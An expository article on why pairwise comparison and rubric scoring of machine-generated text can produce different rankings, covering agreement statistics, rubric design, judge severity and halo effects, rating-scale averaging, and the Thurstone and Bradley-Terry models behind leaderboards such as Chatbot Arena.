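# Pairwise comparison and rubric scoring of machine-generated text, and why they disagree

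## Two ways of asking people how good a text is

In human evaluation of machine-generated text, people read what a language model has written and judge how good it is, usually to find out which of several models writes best. Researchers use it when a computer can't easily check the output, as with stories, essays, legal memos and most long answers to open questions. The two main ways of collecting these judgements, pairwise comparison and rubric scoring, can produce different winners even when the same reader judges the same texts.

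For example, two language models might each write a story for this Reddit prompt: ten legendary dentists review every toothpaste, and nine of them are hunting the tenth. Story A is funny and strange, but it digresses into a dentist's childhood and never quite returns to the plot. Story B runs in good order from the first chase to the last, but has no surprises. A reader who sees them side by side and has to choose the better one picks A. A week later, the same reader scores the stories one at a time, using a sheet that lists three criteria and describes what each score from 1 to 5 means. Story A gets 3 for coherence, 5 for originality and 2 for relevance to the prompt, for a total of 10. Story B gets 5, 2 and 5, for a total of 12, so it now ranks above A.

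This disagreement isn't necessarily an error. The reader may care more about originality than the scoring sheet does; doubling the originality points would put A ahead by 15 to 14. Or the reader may have chosen A for its jokes on a quick first reading, and noticed its holes only when scoring coherence. The first explanation is a reason to trust the choice and the second a reason to trust the scores, but the two results alone can't show which explanation is right.

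The reader first used pairwise comparison, in which a judge sees two texts and says which is better. Researchers combine many of these choices into a ranking, using either the win rate (the share of comparisons that a text or a model wins) or the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns wins and losses into one strength score per text. Education researchers, who have ranked school essays this way, call it comparative judgement. A week later the reader used rubric scoring, in which a judge scores one text at a time against written criteria, and the scores are then added or averaged. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe these as the two dominant methods for benchmarking language models, and complain that researchers rarely justify choosing one over the other.

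### Scales with and without a rubric

In the strict sense that teachers use, a rubric is a list of criteria with a description of weak, middling and strong work for each. People now use the word more loosely. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the rubrics that researchers now write for language models and sorts them by how finely they divide quality. An analytic rubric gives each dimension its own score, like the sheet above. An atomic rubric divides quality into yes-or-no statements, such as "the story explains why the nine dentists want the tenth dead". A holistic rubric gives one overall verdict, and Chen and colleagues treat it more as a forerunner of the rubric than as an example of one.

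A bare rating, by contrast, is a single score on a scale such as 1 to 5 (often called a Likert scale), with little or no description of what each point means. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) deliberately used such scales to imitate common practice. Their question about likability was "How enjoyable do you find the story fragment?", and the only labels on the scale were "lowest" at 1 and "highest" at 5, so readers had to decide for themselves what 2, 3 and 4 meant. Two people can agree that a story is middling and still give it different scores, one a 3 and the other a 4.

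This matters for reading the literature because many studies cited as tests of "ratings" tested bare ratings and not rubrics. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of evaluation practice, report that Howcroft and colleagues examined 478 evaluation questions from published studies. The papers did not define the criterion for 279 of these questions, and did not even name it for 98. The word "fluency" covered 15 different criteria. (Some judges may have received definitions that the papers left out, so the true figures may be somewhat better.) The survey also cites Belz and Kow (2010), who found that rating scales were unintuitive and produced low agreement, and that asking for preferences helped to some extent. Two later studies in the survey found that ratings and relative rankings put texts in much the same order. All of this evidence concerns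 scales on which a text gets a number by itself, so it does not show how well a rubric with carefully described levels would work. The English teachers whom Karpinska and colleagues hired to rate stories on the bare scale suggested afterwards that a standard rubric would have made the job much easier.

### Agreement and what it measures

In testing theory, reliability is how consistent a judgement would be with other judges or on another day. When two of those English teachers rated 60 disputed stories again without seeing their earlier scores, one of them contradicted their own first rating in about 20% of cases. Validity is how well a judgement measures the quality it is meant to measure. If every judge gave a story one point per hundred words, they would always agree, but their scores would measure only length.

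The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two judges say the same thing, but this flatters judges who nearly always give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. It is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so that 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement. Say two judges each call 80 of 100 stories "good" and agree on 74 of the stories. If they had handed out their verdicts at random they would still have agreed on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is 0.06/0.32, or about 0.19. Had each of them called only half the stories good, the same 74% would give a kappa of 0.48.

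Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of judges, to missing scores, and to scales on which 4 versus 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so if judges disagree 40% as much as they would by chance, alpha is 0.6. A negative value means that they agreed less than expected by chance.

Correcting for chance agreement can greatly change how consistent the judges appear. Three English teachers rated 200 machine-written stories for Karpinska and colleagues. All three gave the same grammar score on 24.5% of the stories and the same relevance score on 25.5%, but alpha was 0.00 for grammar and 0.54 for relevance. The grammar scores bunched near the top of the scale, where matches are likely by chance, while the relevance scores spread out. An alpha of zero can therefore mean either that judges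 see different things or that the texts hardly differed on the point in question.

Rank correlation compares whole orderings instead of single verdicts. It runs from −1, for exactly opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones. If one method ranks four stories A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D, then five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed. Kendall's tau is therefore (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho, which is based on how many places each story moved, is 0.8.

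### Why there is no answer key

None of these statistics shows whether a ranking is right. A story has no correct answer, as a sum does, and no tests to pass, as a program does. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) responds to this problem with a test set of 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit, each labelled with a human preference. The best off-the-shelf language model agreed with 73% of those preferences. This figure measures agreement with particular readers, so it can't show whether those readers had good taste.

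The difficulty is worse when comparing methods, because each method amounts to its own definition of quality. Using either rubric scoring or pairwise comparison as the standard for judging the other decides the matter in advance. Yang and colleagues describe the partial solutions researchers have tried. The most common is to check which method gets judges to agree more, but judges can agree on surface features that have little to do with quality, such as length in the example above. Another is to look for outside evidence, such as which of two legal briefs won its case, but the facts or the law can decide a case regardless of how good the briefs are.

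The remaining option is to create texts with an intended order of quality, as Yang and colleagues did. They instructed a language model to produce legal work at three levels of quality, then had lawyers judge the results by both methods. The ranking from pairwise comparisons matched the intended order with a mean Spearman's rho of 0.908, against 0.150 for the ranking from rubric scores. But the researchers set that order themselves, and the texts at the higher levels also tended to be longer, so the result alone doesn't show which method measures quality better.

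Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, argue for better measures of individual attributes of a narrative rather than a single benchmark of "narrative quality." Their approach is similar to an analytic rubric, but it leaves open how to combine the attributes into an overall judgment.

### What researchers actually use

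For some years, researchers used scales and rankings about equally often. Karpinska and colleagues surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 in which crowd workers (people recruited online and paid per task) had judged stories, puns, paraphrases and other open-ended text. Of these papers, 24 used a 5-point scale, 23 had workers rank two or more outputs, and a few did both. Only 5 of the 24 labelled every point on the scale. The other 19 labelled just the ends, so they collected bare ratings.

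More recent practice is more varied. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers on long-form text from the 2024 and 2025 conferences of the main society for computational linguistics. Yes-or-no judgements appeared in 26% of the papers, pairwise comparison in 22%, Likert scales in 22%, other numeric scales in 21%, sorting into categories in 13% and longer rankings in 3%. Rubrics were not counted separately, but only about half the papers described any guidelines for the judges, so many of the scales were probably bare as well. The median number of judges was three among papers that gave the number, and 46% of all the papers reported a figure for agreement between judges.

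Human evaluation has also become less common as researchers have turned to language models as judges. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) report that, across 3,334 papers on text generation, the share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, while the share using model judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked their model judges against people. That check uses the human verdicts as the standard, so a flaw in how people judged carries over into the assessment of the model.

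Large, well-funded benchmarks of professional work show how each method works when applied thoroughly. The best-known rubric example is HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark for questions about health, which Chen and colleagues class as atomic. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) applies its scoring method to law and finance. For this benchmark, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and, for each task, between 10 and 30 criteria that a response either meets or doesn't. Each criterion carries a weight from −10 to +10, with negative weights for faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. A language model then decides which criteria a response meets, so the professionals write down what a good answer contains instead of grading the answers. Experts found it easier to agree on the criteria than on how to apply them. When independent experts reviewed the finished rubrics,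 agreement on whether the criteria were valid was 93.9%, but on whether a given response met a given criterion, two experts reached an average kappa of 0.589. Part of the gap arises because kappa corrects for chance agreement and a percentage doesn't, but applying even a yes-or-no criterion evidently takes judgement.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's comparison-based evaluation, built around tasks from 44 occupations. Experts from the relevant occupation received a request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work, which they ranked. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The main measure is how often a model's work beats or ties with a human professional's. The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, did so 47.6% of the time. Unlike a rubric total, a win rate has no built-in ceiling, because researchers can always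 bring in a stronger opponent, but it doesn't measure how good either piece of work was. Experts could weigh style, layout and appearance along with correctness, and many did. They agreed with one another 71% of the time, which would be a kappa of about 0.42 for an evenly split choice between two texts with no ties allowed.

### Where disagreement comes from

Two rankings of the same texts may differ because of the method, the care and skill of the judges, or the judges' ideas of what makes a text good. The method may explain the case of the reader with the two dentist stories, since only the method and the week changed. The other causes are easiest to see when the method stays the same. The English teachers provide an unusually clear record of them, because Karpinska and colleagues brought two of the teachers together to discuss the 60 stories on which they had differed most.

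Some of the disagreements were lapses, where a teacher later overturned their own score. In others, a teacher lacked general knowledge that the story relied on. Better judges or more time would presumably reduce both kinds. (Crowd workers are a harder case, since many of those in the same study spent less than 40 seconds on a story.) But the teachers also disagreed about slang, even though neither had misread anything. One gave a story a low mark for grammar because the slang was incorrect, while the other gave it a high mark because slang suited the prompt. After discussion, they reached consensus on 80% of the stories, and they still differed on the rest because one was stricter than the other.

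A single agreement statistic doesn't distinguish these kinds of disagreement. Mei and colleagues point out that such figures mix real differences of opinion with the effects of unclear instructions, and Gehrmann and colleagues warn against discarding dissenting judges without knowing why they disagree. The remedies also differ. Adding judges helps with random carelessness, because slips in opposite directions tend to cancel. It doesn't resolve the dispute over slang, where averaging a high mark and a low one gives a middling mark that neither teacher would defend.

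## How rubric scores are produced and where they go wrong

The two English teachers who disagreed about slang had no written rule to consult. A rubric's author decides before the judging starts whether slang is a fault and how many points to deduct for it. This settles some disputes in advance, but it also makes every score depend on the author's decisions, and even a carefully written rubric leaves some sources of error.

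### From criteria to a score

The work starts with choosing criteria. Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, built a benchmark called HANNA, which holds 1,056 short stories by people and by ten text generators. They found that earlier studies of story generation mostly used only two or three criteria, and that the criteria often overlapped from study to study ("faithfulness" and "fidelity" were both versions of relevance to the prompt). They therefore drew on social science research into what makes a good story, settled on six criteria, and wrote out what each point from 1 to 5 means. These are the bottom, middle and top of each scale:

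| Criterion | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | "no relationship with the prompt at all" | "roughly matches the prompt" | "matches the prompt exactly" |
| Coherence | "does not make sense at all" | "mostly makes sense but has some incoherences" | "makes sense from beginning to end" |
| Empathy | characters "seemed apathetic to you" | specific emotions recognisable in at least one character | at least one character "completely involved you" emotionally |
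| Surprise | ending obvious from the start, or nonsensical | ending "predictable after half of the story" | ending surprising, but with enough clues to have predicted it |
| Engagement | "boring", and the reader was "glad it was over" | "mildly interesting" | "so engaged that you wished there was a sequel" |
| Complexity | only one or two characters or concepts | at least one of five features, such as an intricate plot or realistic characters | at least three of the five |

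The complexity description mostly asks the judge to count features, while the engagement description asks the judge to report a feeling. A 1 for surprise can mean either that the ending was dull or that it made no sense, and the score doesn't show which.

Judges then have to learn the scale. In exam marking, they usually practise on sample texts and compare their scores before marking begins. Chhun and colleagues instead relied on instructions and checks for their crowd workers. Workers saw a human-written story for the same prompt to help them calibrate, had to name the first character mentioned, and risked rejection if they finished in under 30 seconds. Three workers scored each story, and the researchers averaged the results. One human-written story got 1, 3 and 4 for complexity, which averages 2.67.

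Chhun and colleagues measured reliability with an intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in the averaged scores comes from the stories rather than the judges. It was highest for complexity, at 0.56, perhaps because counting depends less on taste. But it was only 0.29 for coherence, lower than the 0.46 for engagement, which they call a more subjective criterion. The margins of error are wide, but describing every point on the scale evidently doesn't guarantee that judges will agree.

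The last step is to combine the scores. HANNA's overall score is the plain average of its six criteria, so surprise counts as much as coherence. Equal weights, like any other weights, reflect a choice about which readers' priorities count.

### One overall score, or a checklist for each task

With a holistic rubric, the judge gives one overall score instead of combining scores for separate criteria. The judge reads descriptions of, say, a weak, a competent and an excellent essay, and picks the score that fits best. The judge still decides how much each quality matters, but nobody else can inspect that weighting.

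Checklists are written separately for each task, and the judge only decides whether a text meets each item. The legal tasks that Yang and colleagues used had 2 to 26 criteria each. Some criteria gave points for structure, style and substance, and others took points away for invented facts or irrelevant material. Akyürek and colleagues, whose experts wrote checklists for law and finance, required that each criterion test exactly one thing and that most readers be able to agree on whether a response met it.

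Writing such lists takes a lot of work. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level tasks, describes a typical process. A language model drafts criteria from the task and an expert's reference answer, and an expert then rewrites them, usually into 15 to 40 checkpoints. At least one other expert in the field reviews the list and sends back criteria that fall short, and senior experts spot-check about 30% of the tasks. The human revision seems to be important. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues on 1,147 difficult pairs of responses, replacing model-written criteria with human-written ones improved the accuracy of AI judges by 27% on average. The model-written criteria tended to cover format and length and omit requirements that the task left unstated.

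The usual score is the share of the available points that a text earns:

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights),

with any penalties subtracted from the top line. Suppose a checklist for the prompt about the ten dentists gives 5 points for explaining why nine of them are hunting the tenth, 3 for making at least three dentists distinct characters, and 2 for an ending that settles the hunt. It also takes off 3 for a long passage that doesn't advance the plot. Story A, the funny one that wanders off, explains the hunt and has vivid dentists but loses 3 points for the digression and has no proper ending, so it scores 5 out of 10. Story B explains the hunt and settles it, and scores 7. The digression costs A the same 3 points whether it is tedious or the best part of the story.

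Simple addition also assumes that the criteria are independent. A legal memo might earn points for applying a test correctly after choosing the wrong test. Chen and colleagues describe research showing that simple addition gives undeserved credit when one criterion depends on another in this way.

*Rubricon* (2026), which presents a method for generating and refining checklists automatically, recommends using the fewest criteria that separate better responses from worse ones, cover the mistakes models make, and leave room for future models to improve. It advises leaving out criteria that every existing model would pass, or that are too subjective or complex for a simple checking model to grade reliably. Leaving out subjective or complex criteria is sensible for an automated system, but a fiction rubric built this way would omit most of what readers care about.

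### The case for rubrics

Yang and colleagues got poor results from rubrics but still set out the case for them. A rubric makes its standard explicit, so people can object to the standard as well as the outcome. It also limits the judge's discretion and documents a reason for each score. If Story B's author asks why it didn't get full marks, the judge can say that its dentists weren't distinct enough, which is more useful than hearing that a reader preferred another story.

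Rubric totals should also be comparable over time. A text's score doesn't depend on which other texts were in the study, so in principle a developer can score a new model next year and compare the result with this year's.

Defenders of rubric scoring also value it for diagnosing a system's weaknesses. In HANNA, the story generator HINT scored nearly as well as another generator, XLNet, for relevance (2.29 against 2.39), but far worse for complexity (1.45 against 2.36). HINT's developers could conclude that its stories fit the prompt about as well as XLNet's but are much too thin, whereas a win rate would only show that HINT usually loses.

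These last two advantages depend on the judges. Comparing scores over time requires them to apply the same standard each time, and diagnosis requires them to score each criterion independently of the others.

### Severity

A judge's severity is its tendency to give low or high scores whatever the text. In *NARRA-GYM for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), nine language models each ran an interactive story for eight simulated users, and three AI judges scored all 72 episodes from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Because the judges scored the same episodes, their overall means give a clear measure of severity. The means were 1.97 for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.22 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.58 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two were also among the nine models being judged. The strictest and most lenient judges were 1.61 points apart, more than the gap between the best and worst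 story-writing models on the combined story criteria (3.90 and 2.43).

The strictest and most lenient judges' scores were 1.61 points apart on the same episodes, which is more than the 1.47-point gap between the best and worst story-writing models on the combined story criteria (3.90 and 2.43).

When every judge scores every text, a difference in severity does little harm to the ranking, because a strict judge marks every model down. The three judges largely agreed on the strongest and weakest models and differed mostly on the middle. But if one judge had scored half the models and another judge the rest, severity could have decided the ranking. Subtracting a constant from the lenient judge's scores would not have made the judges' scores match, because Gemini spread the models over 2.28 points and GPT-5.4-mini over only 1.30.

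An AI judge's correlation with human scores doesn't measure how harshly it marks, because adding 100 points to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI judges mark 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest judge's average score was 219 points lower than the most lenient judge's.

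Trained people can agree much more closely than this. On four sets of English-language essays, Sunkavalli found that the average scores of two trained human raters differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the AI judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Part of this gap arises because the highest and lowest scores from a large panel tend to be further apart than the scores of two raters, but after adjusting for panel size, the AI judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters.

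Severity can also change over time, which makes it harder to compare this year's scores with last year's. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the same Brazilian essays scored 133 points lower on average. Re-marking a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect most such shifts. Correcting each judge's average bias against 100 human-marked essays only cut the typical error from 191 points to 160, because most of the error came from disagreement about particular essays.

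### The halo effect

A judge who likes a story can score it higher on everything, including things it does badly. This is the halo effect, and it works with bad impressions too. The three workers who read the exterminator story gave it 5, 2 and 4 for relevance, and each repeated that score for coherence. The halo effect would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if each worker separately judged the story to be as coherent as it was relevant.

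Chhun and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau between each pair of criteria across all the machine-written stories. It ranged from 0.16 for relevance and surprise to 0.62 for coherence and engagement, and averaged 0.41. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.62 means that two criteria put 81% of story pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.16 means 58%. Unrelated criteria would put 50% in the same order.

Chhun and colleagues take these moderate figures as evidence that the six criteria measure different things. That is plausible, but the correlations can't show how much halo the scores contain. A generator that writes coherent stories may also write more engaging ones, so even perfect judges would produce some correlation. Chhun and colleagues also told workers to mark an irrelevant story down only for relevance, and threatened to reject anyone who gave it 1s throughout. This attempt to suppress halo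 may partly explain why relevance had the weakest correlations with the other criteria.

A better test first removes the effect of real quality. Sunkavalli estimated each essay's overall quality and each judge's severity, then checked whether the parts of a judge's scores that these estimates didn't explain were still correlated across criteria. For the AI judges on the Brazilian essays, the raw correlations between criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, but the average correlation after this adjustment was only 0.26. Even this measure is sensitive to how judges are compared. An initial comparison suggested that AI judges had more halo than trained people, but a second one, in which both groups scored the same essays, suggested the opposite.

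Asking for one criterion at a time seems to reduce the halo. When Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper AI judges score each criterion in a separate request, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Human raters could do the same by going through all the stories once for relevance, again for coherence, and so on. For HANNA, they would have to read every story six times.

### What the author didn't foresee

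The dentist checklist has no points for jokes, so a judge who follows it has to ignore the main reason for liking Story A. Yang and colleagues describe this as a known weakness of rubrics, because experienced judges recognise qualities that they would struggle to list in advance. The checklist's author could add a criterion for humour, but the next story might succeed through its atmosphere or an unusual narrator.

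Chen and colleagues cite a formal proof that, for any finite list of criteria, the resulting scores have zero correlation with some possible standard of quality. This is a worst case, and actual readers may not hold such a standard. The proof is mainly a reason not to use one list for many different tasks, since each new task is another chance for the list to omit something that matters.

Adding criteria can make a rubric's total score less useful. Chen and colleagues describe a study that compared rubric scores with business conversion rates. Some criteria tracked conversion closely and others hardly at all, and including the weak criteria in the total reduced the influence of the useful ones.

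Rubrics tend to be better at separating poor work from acceptable work than good work from excellent work. They can't distinguish between texts that all meet the criteria, and in Yang and colleagues' legal study about three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons were ties. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) examines a Korean writing rubric on which machine-written essays got higher totals than students' essays. Scores on the formal criteria clustered near the maximum, and the paper warns that a higher total doesn't mean the writing is better in every respect.

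### How averaging can reverse a preference

Even a judge with perfectly consistent tastes can produce misleading average scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) show this in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* using the economic concept of utility, which here means how good a judge finds a text. They start with a favourable case, in which the judge sees the steps between scale points as equal. On a 5-point scale, the judge still has to turn a finely graded opinion into a whole number. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assume the judge rounds up, so any story worth more than 2 and up to 3 gets a 3.

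Rounding adds an amount r to a story's true value. Stories worth 2.1 and 2.9 both get a 3, so r is 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. A model's average rating is therefore its average true value plus its average r. It follows that if one model's stories gain more from rounding than another's, the ratings overstate its quality relative to the other model, which is the first proposition. The second proposition is that if model X is truly better than model Y, but X's lead is smaller than Y's extra gain from rounding, Y gets the higher average rating.

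Two stories from each model are enough to show it:

| | True value of each story | True average | Ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2.9 and 3.9 | 3.4 | 3 and 4 | 3.5 |
| Model Y | 2.1 and 4.1 | 3.1 | 3 and 5 | 4.0 |

X is better by 0.3, but rounding adds an average of 0.9 to the scores of Y's stories and only 0.1 to those of X's, so Y finishes 0.5 ahead.

Because rounding adds less than one point to any story, a reversal can happen only when the true averages are less than a point apart. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that this is common, since new models are often small improvements on old ones. The propositions don't show how often reversals occur, however. If each model writes hundreds of stories whose values spread smoothly across the scale, rounding adds about half a point to both and the effect nearly cancels. The danger is greatest when one model's stories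 bunch just above a boundary. (In an experiment with stories, 5-point ratings did miss several preferences that the researchers expected.)

The steps on a real rating scale needn't be equal, but averaging the scores treats them as if they were. On HANNA's engagement scale, a 4 means the story almost held the reader to the end, and a 5 means it left the reader wanting a sequel. The step between those scores needn't be the same size as the step from 2 to 3. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers treated the steps on such scales as equal and only one justified doing so.

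An average also hides how a model fails. In Huang and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.6 had the second-best average for story quality, 3.48, but its average for one of the eight simulated users was 1.38. Someone who wanted above all to avoid terrible stories might reasonably choose a model with a lower overall average but no such low average for any one user.

### Judges who use different parts of the scale

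Averaging scores across judges causes further trouble. Suppose two judges score two stories out of 100. The first uses only the range from 40 to 60, and gives Story X 60 and Story Y 40, the strongest preference this judge ever expresses. The second uses the whole scale and mildly prefers Y, giving X 30 and Y 55. Y wins on average, 47.5 to 45, because the second judge's mild preference covers more points than the first judge's strong one. If the first judge had also used the whole scale, X would have won easily.

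Ethayarajh and Jurafsky draw on a proof by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier that this is avoided if the judges agree on which outcomes are the best and worst possible and give those outcomes the same top and bottom values. Giving every judge the same rating scale doesn't ensure that they meet this condition.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend two main changes. The first is a continuous scale, such as a slider from 0 to 100, which removes the rounding problem. The rubric loses some of its usefulness, however, because its author can't describe every point on the scale. The second is to give judges two reference texts, one as good as possible and one as bad as possible, so that they share the same top and bottom of the scale. They add that averaging scores is safe only if no single output, such as an offensive one, could make a model unusable. Machine translation comes close to meeting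 these conditions. Its main annual competition has used continuous scales since 2017, provides correct translations for reference and employs translators as judges.

The same solution doesn't work for stories because readers won't agree on a single best response to a prompt. Judges might agree that gibberish belongs at the bottom of the scale, but a comic story and a tragic one can both be superb. Chhun and colleagues showed their workers human-written stories as a common point of comparison, but workers scored such stories only 3.76 on average, and 3.15 for surprise, so they didn't mark the top of the scale. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky consider a single reference of this kind a partial remedy at best.

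After using AI judges, Huang and colleagues gave the same rubric to human readers but stopped relying on the size of the scores. Twelve people each tried between three and eight models, scored them on scales that described every point, and could adjust their earlier scores. The researchers then converted each person's scores into a ranking and combined the rankings. This removes differences in how harshly people score and how they use the scale, but it also discards information about how much better one story was than another.

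## How pairwise choices become a ranking

Huang and colleagues collected scores from their readers and then kept only the order. Pairwise comparison collects just the order, through choices between two texts at a time. Many of these choices contradict one another, so researchers need a rule for combining them into one ranking.

### Thurstone's varying impressions

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that a person who compares the same two samples of handwriting on different days doesn't always prefer the same one. His explanation was that a text makes a somewhat better or worse impression each time, and the reader picks whichever text makes the better impression at that moment. The better text nearly always wins when the two are far apart in quality, but the weaker one often wins when they are close, because their ranges of impressions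 overlap. The share of choices that each text wins therefore shows how far apart they are in quality.

To calculate that distance, Thurstone defined the scale so that the impressions of a text follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The simplest version of the law assumes that impressions vary by the same amount for every text, and that the impression one text makes doesn't affect the other. It is

S_A − S_B = √2 × x_AB,

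where S_A and S_B are the usual positions of texts A and B on the scale, and x_AB is the number of standard deviations on a normal curve that corresponds to A's share of the choices. The unit is the standard deviation of the impressions that a single text makes, and √2 appears because both impressions vary. If A wins 50% of the choices, the distance is 0. If A wins 70%, x_AB is 0.52 and the distance is 0.74. If A wins every time, the formula gives no finite distance, because nothing shows how far the weaker text would have to improve before it started to win.

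Thurstone called this scale "at best an artificial construct". It needs no physical quantity behind it, so it works for handwriting or stories as well as for weights, but there is also nothing outside the judgements to check it against. *Three Psychophysical Laws*, another of Thurstone's papers, points out that the percentages show how often judgements agree, not how often they are correct.

The law originally described one person judging the same pair many times. With stories, earlier readings would influence later judgments, so researchers pool the choices of many readers instead. Thurstone thought this was safe as long as the group wasn't split by prejudices for or against particular features of the texts.

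### The Bradley-Terry formula

Most current rankings of language models use the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The formula is

P(i beats j) = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_i − u_j)).

Here P is the probability that a judge prefers text i to text j, and γ_i and γ_j (gamma) are the texts' strengths, which are always positive. The second form uses scores u_i and u_j, the natural logarithms of the strengths, and e is about 2.718. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, explains that this model replaces the curve in Thurstone's simplest version with the logistic curve, which is slightly different and easier to work with.

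The formula is easiest to use with odds, which are wins divided by losses. Suppose readers compare the two stories about the ten dentists, and A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons. The odds are 7/3, or 2.33, so A is 2.33 times as strong as B. Then add a Story C, which B beats in 6 of 10 comparisons. Those odds are 6/4, so B is 1.5 times as strong as C. Multiplying the two ratios makes A 3.5 times as strong as C. The model therefore predicts that A will beat C with probability 3.5/4.5, or about 78%, although nobody has compared them. Thurstone's formula also gives 78%.

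If readers then compare A with C and each wins half the time, the result doesn't match the prediction. In ten comparisons, this could easily be chance. But if every pair had been compared a thousand times with these same percentages, no set of strengths could reproduce all three results. The model's best fit puts A first, with a 60% chance of beating either rival, and ties B with C, even though readers preferred B to C 60% of the time. Perhaps readers thought mostly about jokes when comparing A with B, and mostly about plot when comparing A with C. A single score per story can't represent that, nor can it represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

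With more texts, a computer searches for the scores that make all the recorded choices most probable. Unlike win rates, these scores account for the strength of the opposing texts, so a story that wins 60% of its comparisons against strong stories gets a higher score than one that wins 60% against weak ones.

The best-known use of the formula is a public website that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena*. Visitors ask two unnamed language models a question, read both answers and vote for the better one. The site, now called Arena, at first used the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. On that scale, A's predicted lead over C is 218 points. Elo updates the ratings after every contest, and changes them more after an upset than after an expected result. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks language models by the preferences of clinicians,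 includes Elo ratings in which a single result can change a model's rating by at most 4 points. Under that limit, A would gain 0.9 points for beating C, while C would gain 3.1 for beating A. Elo ratings depend partly on the order in which the votes arrive. Bradley-Terry scores use all the votes at once, and Chiang and colleagues switched to them because they give better estimates.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

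A set of n texts has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of n. Ten stories make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. HANNA, the collection that Chhun and colleagues scored with their six criteria, has 1,056 stories, which would make 557,040 pairs.

Judges don't need to see every pair. The Bradley-Terry model estimates only one score per text, and it can infer how A compares with C from their results against B. *Comparing the simplified pairs method*, a paper on exam standards, cites research suggesting that each text needs at least 10 comparisons. For HANNA that would mean 5,280 comparisons, or about 1% of the possible pairs. Each comparison involves two stories, so judges would have to do 10,560 readings. Chhun and colleagues' rubric scoring took 3,168, three for each story.

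The comparisons must link all the texts, directly or through other texts. If judges compare comic stories only with comic stories and tragic ones only with tragic ones, the results can't show how the two groups rank against each other. Leaderboards can have a milder form of this problem when they retire old models, because the retired models may have been the main link between others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Arena, argues that such removals contribute to unreliable rankings.

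Researchers have fewer items to compare when they rank models instead of individual texts. In January 2024, Chatbot Arena had about 50 models, which form about 1,225 pairs, and had collected 240,000 votes, an average of nearly 200 per pair. Each vote usually compares two new answers to a new question, and it counts toward the ranking of the models that wrote them.

If one model almost always beats another, one more win adds little information, so Chiang and colleagues tested a rule that favours the pairs whose results would reduce uncertainty most. For estimating how often each model beats each other model, random selection needed 54% more votes than the rule to reach the same precision. For estimating the Bradley-Terry scores, which determine the ranking, it needed only 5% more. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, gives public models roughly equal chances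 of selection and weights the votes to correct for any unevenness. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard.

### What to do with ties

Thurstone's method did not allow judges to answer "equal", so a judge who saw no difference still had to pick one. Chatbot Arena also lets judges choose "tie" or "both are bad". Researchers can drop the ties, count each as half a win and half a loss, or extend the statistical model to estimate the probability of a tie.

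The treatment of ties can change the scores considerably. Suppose that in 100 comparisons A wins 42, B wins 18, and 40 are ties. If ties are dropped, A has won 70% of the remaining comparisons and leads by 147 points on the Elo scale. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, A has won 62% and leads by 85. A ranks first either way, but in a larger field, where some pairs tie more often than others, the choice could also change the order.

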